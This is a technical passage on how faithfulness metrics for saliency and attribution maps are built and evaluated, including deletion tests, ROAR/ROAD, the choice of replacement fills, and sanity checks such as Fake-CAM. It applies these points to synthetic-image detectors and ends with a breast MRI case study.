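I is a random perturbation that lists the amount subtracted from each input, and E_I is the average over many perturbations. The sum is the drop the map predicts and the square bracket is the actual drop, so a lower score is better. In this formula, φᵢ is the predicted drop per unit subtracted from input i.

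For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1. Attributions of (3, 1) match both drops, so the infidelity is 0. Attributions of (6, 2) rank the inputs just as well, and both correlations are perfect, but the attributions overestimate the drops by 3 and 1. If each input is set to zero equally often, the infidelity is (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

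This sensitivity to size makes infidelity poor for comparing models. If a network's logits and a map's attributions both double, the infidelity quadruples. When infidelity is computed on probabilities, saturation can give a useless map an excellent score. In the five-patch example, a map of zeros has an infidelity of about 0.00007 on the confident image and 0.11 on the uncertain one, because removing a patch hardly lowers the probability for the confident image.

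*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that many existing attribution methods can be understood as minimising infidelity for a particular kind of perturbation, so the choice of perturbation may largely determine which method scores best.

### Patches that back each other up

Removing one region at a time misses evidence that appears in more than one place. Suppose a classifier's logit for "car" rises by 1 if at least one wheel is visible. In an image showing two wheels, removing either one alone leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1.

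| | Drop when removed alone | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Back wheel | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Licence plate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-deletion score | | 0.33 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation over all pairs | | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Map 2 assigns the wheels no more importance than the sky, yet it gets a perfect score when regions are deleted one at a time. Map 1 divides the importance between the two wheels and scores much worse. When regions are deleted in pairs, Map 1 scores better than Map 2, because one of the pairs contains both wheels. But deleting pairs would not detect evidence that appears in three places, and researchers rarely know in advance how many copies there are.

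Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion treats the model as if it handled each patch independently, which a real network need not do. They argue that every deletion test replaces the model with a simpler approximation, and that no one level of simplicity is correct. This defence is reasonable for comparing maps on networks that spread their evidence in similar ways, but weaker if one network depends on a single clue and another detects the same clue throughout the image.

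### Detail within a patch

On a 224 × 224 image, each of 16 patches contains 3,136 pixels. A map can highlight the wrong corner of a patch without affecting the score, because only the patch's total counts. Smaller patches show more detail, but they need more runs of the network and produce smaller drops. Testing every pixel separately would take 50,176 runs per image. Hesse and colleagues also rule out testing only the most interesting pixels, because choosing them by image content would reintroduce class information.

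### Blank maps

The Spearman correlation is undefined for a map that gives every patch the same value, because it divides by the spread of the ranks, which is then zero. Shanklin and colleagues note that faithfulness correlation likewise requires both the attributions and the drops to vary.

Grad-CAM's final ReLU produces a blank map whenever every cell is negative. Partly blank maps have a milder problem, which is that ties limit their score. If 12 of 16 patches tie at zero and the drops are all different, the rank correlation is at most 0.76, even when the map correctly ranks the other four patches as the top four.

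Researchers can leave blank maps out of the average or count them as 0, and this choice can create or hide a link between faithfulness and competence. Suppose a detector is strong on one generator's images and weak on another's, and its non-blank maps average 0.5 on both. If 5% of the maps are blank for the first generator and 40% for the second, leaving them out gives 0.5 for both, while counting them as 0 gives 0.475 and 0.30.

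Some programs break ties by position in the image, which is worse than either rule because a blank map then gets an ordinary-looking score that depends only on where the important patches are.

Leaving out blank maps makes sense if the question is whether the other maps are correct. Counting blank maps as 0 better reflects the experience of a user who asked for an explanation and got none. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* describes the metric without giving a rule for blank maps. Reporting the share of blank maps in each group, along with the score under both rules, would let readers see how much of a correlation with competence depends on blank maps.

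## What replaces a removed region, and how it changes the score

A standard image classifier accepts only complete images, so every deletion test has to put something where the removed region was. Common choices are black, grey, the mean colour, random values or a blurred copy of the original. Each produces a picture unlike the network's training data, which is the basis for the best-known criticism of deletion tests, the out-of-distribution objection.

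Suppose a researcher covers a dog's face with a grey square and the classifier's score for "dog" falls. The score may have fallen because the classifier relied on the face, or because the square added sharp edges and a uniform patch to the photograph.

If the square had the same effect everywhere, a rank-based score would be safe, since adding a constant to every drop leaves the ranks unchanged. The trouble is that the effect can depend on where the square lands. Grey stands out more on bright grass than on a dark collar, for example. In this invented case, the two effects on the logit simply add up:

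| Patch | Drop from lost evidence | Drop from the square itself | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Collar | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A map that correctly ranks the face first, the collar second and the grass third gets a rank correlation of only 0.5, because the test wrongly puts the grass above the collar.

The objection is especially serious for detectors of synthetic images, which often rely on faint statistics of neighbouring pixels, such as camera noise or the regular traces that a generator leaves behind. Blurring a region or filling it with a flat colour removes this fine detail. Blurring a patch of a real photograph might therefore raise the "fake" score even if the original patch had no influence on the decision. In a fake image, blurring a patch removes the generator's traces but may also add a suspicious texture, so the two effects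 on the score can partly cancel.

### Retraining after removal

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was evidently still there, although the first network couldn't use it.

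Their remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), builds this retraining into the test:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Accuracy should fall more steeply for a better map. Hooker and colleagues first tried the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst ranking look like a good one. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until the useless inputs were gone.

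On three collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute a map for each of several noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps and VarGrad takes their variance. The full study required training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, or 2,700 networks in total.

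ROAR's main weakness is that it scores a different model from the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or the same information was available elsewhere in the image.

The second possibility can give a perfectly faithful map a poor score. Suppose the horse classifier from the first section relies entirely on the source tag, and every horse picture has one. A faithful map marks the tag. Once the tag is gone, a retrained network can learn what horses look like, so its accuracy hardly changes and the map scores poorly, even though it marked the shortcut that the original classifier used. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attribution with generated baselines, describes ROAR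 as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, whereas AOPC measures one particular model.

This makes ROAR a poor tool for relating faithfulness to competence. A detector may fail on one generator's images because it never learned that generator's traces. If retraining includes those images, the new detector may well learn the traces and no longer have the weakness the researcher wanted to study.

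### How the shape of the hole can give away the class

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the network can learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test removes pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can then get every answer right from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good map scores badly.

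Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information. C is again the class and M the mask, and x′ is the image after filling:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is everything the filled image reveals about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the pixel values reveal once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask reveals by its shape or position. The third is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known.

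If the fill is a colour that occurs nowhere else, the image shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals counts towards the result. In the left–right example, the hole supplies one full bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even if the remaining pixels reveal nothing. If the hole is hard to see, the third term nearly cancels the second.

Remove and Debias (ROAD), a method from Rong and colleagues, tries to hide which pixels were removed. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which they call noisy linear imputation. They report that the ranking of attribution methods then depends much less on whether the test removes the most or the least important pixels first. They also found that, with this fill, skipping retraining made no significant difference and cut computation by up to 99%. Without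 retraining, ROAD scores the original network rather than a retrained one.

The fill is still an approximation. Averaging neighbours works well for scattered pixels, but across a large hole it produces a smooth surface that looks much like blur. That may be harmless for a network that recognises birds, but for a detector that depends on noise and fine texture, the added noise would have to resemble real image noise, and the method doesn't ensure that it does.

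### Why blurrier maps score better

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, presented in revised form at a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo describe another weakness that ROAR and ROAD share. They took finished attribution maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the largest one nearby. Neither operation uses the model, so neither can add information about it. Song and colleagues then compared the processed maps with the originals on three image collections, making 81 comparisons for each combination of test and operation.

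| Test | Better score after taking the local maximum | Better score after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

The likely reason is the shape of the holes. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can often recover what a scattered pixel contained from the pixels around it, but it can't do the same for a solid block. Song and colleagues compared two removal patterns that ignore the model entirely, random pixels and one random rectangle, on a collection of bird photographs:

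| Share of image removed | Accuracy after retraining, random pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR than the scattered pixels, although neither explains anything. Across attribution methods, mask smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

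This casts some doubt on the original ROAR ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two top-ranked methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Those two methods may have ranked higher because they identified the important regions better, or only because the pixels they removed were more contiguous.

Song and colleagues also prove that a map's ROAR score can improve even when the map loses all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. The original map highlights one of the two pixels, depending on the model. A processed version always highlights the first. Removing the first pixel destroys the label information, so the processed map gets the best possible score, even for a model that uses only the second pixel.

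The single-deletion score avoids this particular bias, because it removes the same square patches whatever the map looks like.

### Filling with generated content

An image-completion model can fill the removed region with plausible content, for instance by replacing a dog's face with more of the garden behind it. This leaves no grey square or obvious edges, and Hesse and colleagues mention it as a way to reduce the out-of-distribution problem.

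*GANMEX* applies a related idea to the maps themselves, using a generative network to produce the baseline image. In its ROAR comparison, these maps did better than maps made with a blank baseline, and occlusion with generated content did best overall. This is evidence that generated content can help make a map, but it doesn't show that generated content makes a deletion test fair.

The generator may put the removed evidence back. If the rest of the image shows a dog's body and a collar, the generator is likely to paint a dog's face above the collar. The classifier's output then barely changes, so the face appears unimportant in the test. The score also depends on the generator, a second network with its own training data and errors.

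Filling removed regions with generated pixels is nearly self-defeating when the classifier is a detector of synthetic images. In a real photograph, it inserts the kind of material the detector is supposed to find. In a fake image, it replaces one generator's traces with another's. If the detector recognises the second generator well and the first poorly, removing a region could make the image look more fake to the detector, however little that region had contributed to the original score.

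Transformers process an image as a set of patches, so removed patches can be left out instead of filled in. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) did this for a breast MRI classifier by blocking the network's attention to the removed patches. A network that has always received complete sets of patches may still respond oddly when some are missing.

### Training the network to expect missing regions

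Instead of making damaged images look normal, a researcher can fine-tune the network on them so that they are no longer outside its training data. IDSDS does this with single missing patches, and *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to larger removals.

They first fine-tune a copy of the network on images with randomly chosen parts removed, up to a fraction β of the image. As with IDSDS, the random masks contain no information about the class, and the same copy works for every attribution method.

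They then take the s highest-ranked elements of a map and remove a random selection of them. The share removed is

α = min(α₀, βN / s)

where α₀ is the share the researcher asked for and N is the number of elements in the image. Suppose an image has 196 patches, β is 0.1, and a map highlights 98 patches. Removing half of the highlighted patches would take out 49, far more than the network saw missing during fine-tuning. The formula lowers α from 0.5 to 0.2, so the test removes 19. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy, averaged over random selections. A companion score removes low-ranked elements in the same way, and there a small loss is better.

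To check the method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's maps. They therefore knew the correct order of the resulting explanations in advance, provided that the original maps were faithful. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. Deletion without fine-tuning sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the ground truth.

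The cap limits how much of the image is missing but not how the missing parts are arranged. Fine-tuning scatters the holes over the whole image, while the test concentrates them in the highlighted area, so a compact map can still produce a pattern unfamiliar to the classifier.

The score also measures changes in accuracy rather than changes in the logit. A confident detector might keep the correct label whichever tenth of the image is removed, so every map would score close to zero. For images near the decision boundary, the same loss of evidence flips many labels. F-Fidelity therefore reduces the out-of-distribution problem, but its score still depends on the model's confidence, the same dependence that makes deletion curves hard to compare.

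### Is the adapted network still the one to explain?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution scores predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the model was trained on the altered inputs, or explicitly regularised to handle them. By this definition, a deletion test on an ordinary classifier is invalid even if the attribution map accurately predicts the drops in score, because those drops reflect unreliable outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

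The report comes from Guide Labs, which builds language models meant to meet these conditions, so the company has an interest in the strict definition. Its models train on text with words masked out, so they learn a representation of a missing word. This is the cleanest solution, because researchers test the same model that people use. An image classifier could have the same property if its developers included masked images in training from the start.

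Most classifiers have no such training, and adapting them later changes the model being studied. ROAR changes it most because it retrains the model from random weights, while fine-tuning changes it less. Besides the similar outputs and Grad-CAM maps already described, Hesse and colleagues found that randomly selected channels in the last convolutional layer responded to roughly the same images before and after fine-tuning.

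Similar accuracy would be much weaker evidence. Madsen and colleagues cite work showing that models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input. A fine-tuned network could keep its accuracy while shifting some weight from one cue to another, and its maps could then be faithful to the new weighting but not the original one.

The choice is therefore between a questionable test of the original network and a sounder test of a slightly different, adapted one. The second seems preferable for ranking attribution methods in general, but an audit of a detector already in use has to include the original network. Running both tests would show whether the conclusion depends on the adaptation.

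Fine-tuning can also change competence, as it did for BagNet-33, so a study of competence should measure accuracy and faithfulness on the same version of the network. In addition, fine-tuning makes holes familiar only in images like those used for the fine-tuning. A fake from an unseen generator may be unfamiliar to the detector even when intact, and adding such fakes to the fine-tuning data would teach the detector to catch them.

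### Reporting more than one replacement

No fill is neutral, so a faithfulness study should use at least two and report whether they give the same ranking of the attribution methods, networks or groups of images being compared. The fills should disturb the image in different ways. Blur removes fine detail but keeps the rough colours, whereas the mean colour removes both and adds a visible edge. Testing a random map with each fill shows how much damage the fill does when no explanation guides the choice of regions.

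Hesse and colleagues found a stable ranking across fills, but they had fine-tuned the network for each fill and tested it on ordinary photographs. The ranking may not be stable for unmodified networks or forensic detectors. In tests on two detectors of AI-generated photographs, discussed below, switching the fill between blur and mean colour reversed the sign of the result.

If the ordering changes with the fill, the study's conclusion applies only to the fill it used. If the ordering stays the same, the conclusion is stronger but still not certain, because two fills can share a defect. For example, blur and mean colour both lack camera noise, so a detector that relies on noise could give consistent but misleading results with both. A patch of real texture from elsewhere in the same image is a useful third fill for such a detector, because it replaces the content but keeps much of the noise.

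## Testing the faithfulness metrics themselves

Deletion curves, single-deletion scores and retraining tests can disagree about the same map, so researchers have to decide which to believe. Nobody has the true attributions for a trained network, so researchers can't compare the scores with them. They can instead check whether a metric gives consistent results and agrees with other metrics. They can also test it on artificial cases where they know the answer, and on maps that should score poorly.

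### Reliability

Psychologists have long tested traits they can't observe directly. They call a test valid if it measures the intended trait, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability isn't enough, because a test can be consistently wrong.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to faithfulness metrics. They used each metric to rank the attribution methods separately on each image, then measured how well the rankings agreed across images. They tested a small network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They made maps of all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and, as a trivial control, an edge detector.

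They scored the maps with AOPC, removing up to 100 pixels, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. In the second case, a smaller loss is better. They also used a single-pixel version of the single-deletion score, based on the Pearson correlation. For each metric, they replaced pixels with either the mean colour or random colours.

The statistic for agreement between examiners is Krippendorff's alpha:

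α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings, and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the values for the four real methods:

| Metric | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
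| AOPC, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to only 0.48, so a method that scores best on one image may score worst on another.

The metrics also differed on which images had the better maps. The correlation between the single-pixel score and AOPC (most important first) ranged from 0.00 for one attribution method to 0.34 for another. Even two versions of the AOPC test that differed only in replacement colour had a correlation of just 0.58 to 0.77 for the real methods.

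Reversing the order of removal reversed the ranking of the methods, and the edge detector was among the top-scoring methods when the least important pixels were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that it scored well because it gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and overwriting those areas with the mean colour removes little that the network needs.

They conclude that rankings of attribution methods based on such metrics can be untrustworthy. They also stress that they tested only one network, so their results show what can go wrong but not how often.

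An average can be stable even when agreement between single images is low. The average scores in this study had very narrow confidence intervals, and the stable rankings in the 2024 IDSDS study are an even better reason to trust averages. Neither study supports using a score to judge one map of one image. Random error in the scores also tends to weaken any correlation between faithfulness and competence.

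AOPC scores for different attribution methods tended to rise and fall together from image to image, with average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67. Tomsett and colleagues count this as a form of reliability. But it also suggests that much of the score depends on the image and on how the network reacts to perturbed pixels, regardless of the attribution map, which matters when comparing groups of images. Frog pictures, for instance, generally had better AOPC scores than other classes when the most important pixels were perturbed first, and worse scores when the least important were.

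The results also depended on the network's confidence, which was above 99% on 59% of the test images. When the least important pixels were removed first, methods that assign negative attributions did worse than a random order, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was 0.8 or lower. A study that used this metric to compare confident and uncertain groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same methods.

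### Agreement between metrics

When two metrics disagree, one of them may be inaccurate, or they may be measuring different things. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second is often true, because people can interpret the same map as different claims about the model. One reader may take a highlighted region to be necessary for the prediction, and another may take it to be sufficient.

They write eight criteria in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the rule for assessing each comparison, and the way of combining the assessments. The criteria fall into three groups according to what they require of an explanation:

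- **The attributions should predict or track changes in the output.** Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test this.
- **Disturbing the highlighted features should change the output.** Comprehensiveness and AOPC test this, as does the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which adds noise to the top-ranked features.
- **The highlighted features should be enough, or the others should not matter.** Sufficiency and insertion test whether the highlighted features are enough. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) tests whether disturbing the others leaves the output alone.

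Shanklin and colleagues use a model with four inputs and an output of 20 to prove that three of these criteria can conflict. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each map's two top-ranked inputs count as the highlighted part.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
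|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first map gives the exact effect of removing each input, so its infidelity is zero. But its two top-ranked inputs on their own produce an output of only 1, because the model depends on combinations of inputs. The third map highlights the two inputs whose joint removal lowers the output most, although removing either one alone has little effect. A different map does best on each of the three scores, even though none of the scores contains a measurement error.

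The proof shows that reversals are possible, but Shanklin and colleagues don't measure how often they occur in real networks. The weak correlations on CIFAR-10 suggest that disagreement is common there. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example from a film-review classifier. When sufficiency and another metric were used to rank four explanations of one sentence, each ranked last the explanation that the other ranked first. Shanklin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that judged some metrics too unreliable for real use.

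Some of the disagreement in the CIFAR-10 study probably comes from measurement error. Mean-colour and random-colour AOPC both measure how fast the output falls when the top-ranked pixels are replaced, so the correlation of 0.58 between them looks like error introduced by the replacement, and better measurement could bring them closer. The single-pixel score measures something different from AOPC, so the two need not agree even if both were measured perfectly.

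Shanklin and colleagues recommend that an evaluator state which specification of faithfulness a score uses and justify that choice by the purpose of the explanation. Their case study concerns the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice, so a fair division of responsibility may not give the applicant the most useful advice.

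Claims about competence also need to include the metric. "Maps are more faithful where the detector is more accurate" could be true if faithfulness is measured by the order of single-patch effects but false if it is measured by sufficiency.

### Cases with a known answer

A researcher can create images in which the labels depend on known features, train a network on them and check whether its attribution maps mark those features. The correct map is still uncertain, because the network may learn to use other features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects near the edge, so a map that correctly ignored the centre would have failed this check.

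Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their networks by hand. The main network decides which colour covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches on a plain background. It recognises a colour value N, a whole number from 0 to 255, with two small formulas:

above_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

match_N(x) = ReLU(above_{N−1}(x) − above_N(x))

For whole numbers, above_i(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so match_N(x) is 1 only if x equals N. Combining the results for red, green and blue gives a colour detector:

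detect(r, g, b) = ReLU(match_R(r) + match_G(g) + match_B(b) − 2)

This is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels, and the counts are the logits. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters, and pixels of the same colour matter equally.

One version of the network ignores colours it wasn't built to recognise. In another, unfamiliar colours activate extra channels with random connections to the counting layers, which imitates a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar input. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched the known features and by three common metrics, then correlated the rankings. Sensitivity-N, one of the three metrics, closely resembles the faithfulness correlation.

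| Metric | Correlation with the known ranking, erratic response | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This is unusually direct evidence for the out-of-distribution objection, because the two versions differ only in how they respond to unfamiliar colours. It also favours correlation-based metrics over curve-based ones, at least for this network. Insertion matched the known ranking poorly even without the erratic response. Part of the mismatch may come from the comparison itself, since insertion uses only the order of the pixels, while the known ranking also depends on how much attribution each pixel receives.

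*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead uses a trained network and images from which parts can be removed cleanly. The dataset contains 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, with each part chosen from several designs. The software can render the same bird without its beak, rather than covering the beak with a grey square. The training images include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that the remaining parts would fit, so the network learns to classify incomplete birds.

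The test scores a map with a version of the single-deletion score that removes bird parts instead of patches. Hesse and colleagues call the measured drops estimates of "ground truth", in quotation marks, because single deletion ignores how the parts work together. The test can show whether a map matches the effects of cleanly removing single parts, but not whether single deletion is the right measure of faithfulness, because the reference values themselves come from single deletion. The group's later IDSDS applied the idea of training with missing parts to ordinary photographs, where known parts and clean removals aren't available.

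*FunnyBirds* also includes a test that doesn't rely on measured drops. If only one species has both a certain beak and a certain tail, those two parts are enough to identify it. A nearly perfect classifier must use at least one sufficient set of parts, so its map should mark one. This reasoning fails for a weak classifier, which may be using almost anything. The researchers exclude misclassified images from this test.

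That restriction leaves a serious gap for a study of competence. The hand-built colour counter is also correct by design on the images it was made for, so neither benchmark shows whether a metric works equally well on strong and weak classifiers. To fill this gap, a researcher could hand-build a network that counts the wrong colours or adds noise to its counts, and still know exactly which pixels it used.

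Chan and colleagues propose a statistic for summarising how well a metric does when one explanation is better than another. They call it diagnosticity:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

A metric F that ranked explanations at random, without ties, would have a diagnosticity of 50%. Chan and colleagues had no explanations of known quality, so they took u from a published attribution method and gave v random scores. They used 8,000 such pairs for each of three text collections and two classifiers, the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network.

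| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of top words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric does so badly because removing one word seldom changes the label, so most pairs are tied. BERT was the more accurate classifier on all three collections, but comprehensiveness had a higher diagnosticity for BERT on only two of them. The metric therefore did not consistently work better on the more accurate model, though a comparison of only two classifiers is weak evidence.

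Chan and colleagues prove that if each u is more faithful than its v with probability above 1 − ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε. This bound is useful only if ε is small. If a quarter of the published methods' explanations were worse than random ones, a perfect metric would score only 75%. A small ε is hard to take for granted for photographs, where Hooker and colleagues found several well-known methods no better than random under ROAR. Ranking explanations above uniform noise is also an easy test, because a metric could pass it by rewarding smooth maps or maps that mark the centre of the picture.

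Success on an artificial case is weaker evidence than failure. Attribution methods are generally presented as working on any network of a given type, and Zhang and colleagues point out that one network on which a method fails refutes this, while success on one network doesn't establish it. The same applies to metrics. However, a failure still has to be relevant to the network being studied. A trained detector of synthetic images doesn't count pixels of fixed colours, so a metric's failure on the colour counter is a reason for caution when using it on such a detector, but doesn't show how large the error would be.

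### Maps that should fail

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no ground truth. It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, recomputes the saliency map and compares it with the original. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. Poolpol and colleagues summarise the result as showing that saliency methods can be insensitive to a model's parameters or labels. An edge detector is the extreme case, since its map does not depend on the network at all.

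A worthless map can pass the parameter randomisation check. For example, noise generated from the network's weights would change completely when the weights change. A reasonable map can also appear to fail. In a picture of one object on a blank background, a trained network and a random one can both respond mainly to the object, because there is nothing else to respond to, so faithful maps of the two would look alike. The amount of change also depends on the image and on how the researcher compares the maps, and maps from noisy methods may change more than maps from smooth ones. The check can therefore catch maps that ignore the network, but a larger change is not evidence of greater faithfulness.

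In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) designed a bad map to test the metrics. Their Fake-CAM gives every cell of the grid the value 1 except the top-left cell, which gets 0, so it marks every part of the picture as equally important apart from one corner.

They scored it on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, multiplying each image by its map to get the highlighted part. Besides Average Drop, they used Average Increase, the share of images for which the network's confidence is higher on the highlighted part alone than on the full image. The table gives results for VGG-16, with real class activation methods for comparison.

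| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM has a nearly perfect Average Drop because multiplying the image by its map changes almost nothing. Poppi and colleagues write that it beats the real methods on both Average Drop and Average Increase for all six networks they tested. Their results support this for Average Drop, but Score-CAM has a higher Average Increase on two of the networks. The deletion test clearly shows that Fake-CAM is a poor explanation, but the insertion test on VGG-16 still ranks it above Grad-CAM.

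Fake-CAM might not score badly on single deletion either. With 16 patches, it ranks the top-left patch last and the other 15 equal. The rank correlation is 0.42 if removing that corner has the smallest effect. If the corner is on average the fourth least important patch, which is plausible for photographs with the subject in the middle, the average score is about 0.25, close to Grad-CAM's IDSDS of 0.236 on ResNet-50. A positive score may therefore reflect only that the subject is usually near the centre, so the detector tests in the next section compare every map with trivial controls.

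Poppi and colleagues propose a replacement, ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other quantities:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) )

Coherency is high if the map stays the same when the method runs again on the highlighted image, and complexity is high if the map covers a large area. Fake-CAM has the maximum complexity, so its ADCC is close to zero.

A different trivial map would score much higher. Suppose a fixed blob covers a quarter of every image and lowers confidence by 33%, as Grad-CAM does on ResNet-50. Its coherency is 1 because it never changes, and its complexity is 0.25, so its ADCC is 0.78. This matches the best real method on the same network, even though the blob contains no information about the model. ADCC solves the problem that Fake-CAM revealed, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful.

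These metrics remain in use. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, describes Average Drop and Average Increase as widely used in one line of work and notes that ADCC appears in recent comparisons.

### A case study on breast MRI

Several of these problems arise together in a medical study by Poolpol and colleagues from September 2026. They trained a transformer to sort 1,022 scans of single breasts into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. Its accuracy on the 116 test scans was 0.57, and its AUC was 0.81 for malignant cases and 0.69 for each of the other two classes. They tested seven attribution methods with deletion and insertion curves, in steps of 5% of the image.

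For deletion, they compared four ways of removing a patch. The "black" and "white" methods set it to intensities outside the range in the test scans, a third set it to the lowest intensity in the same scan, and attention masking blocked it inside the transformer. The scores are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
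|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order does about as well as any method and slightly better than HiResCAM, probably because the extreme value disrupts the network wherever it appears. With attention masking, every method in the table does far better than the random order. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (which combines attention weights with gradients) are the best two methods with every replacement, but the order between them varies and the differences are small.

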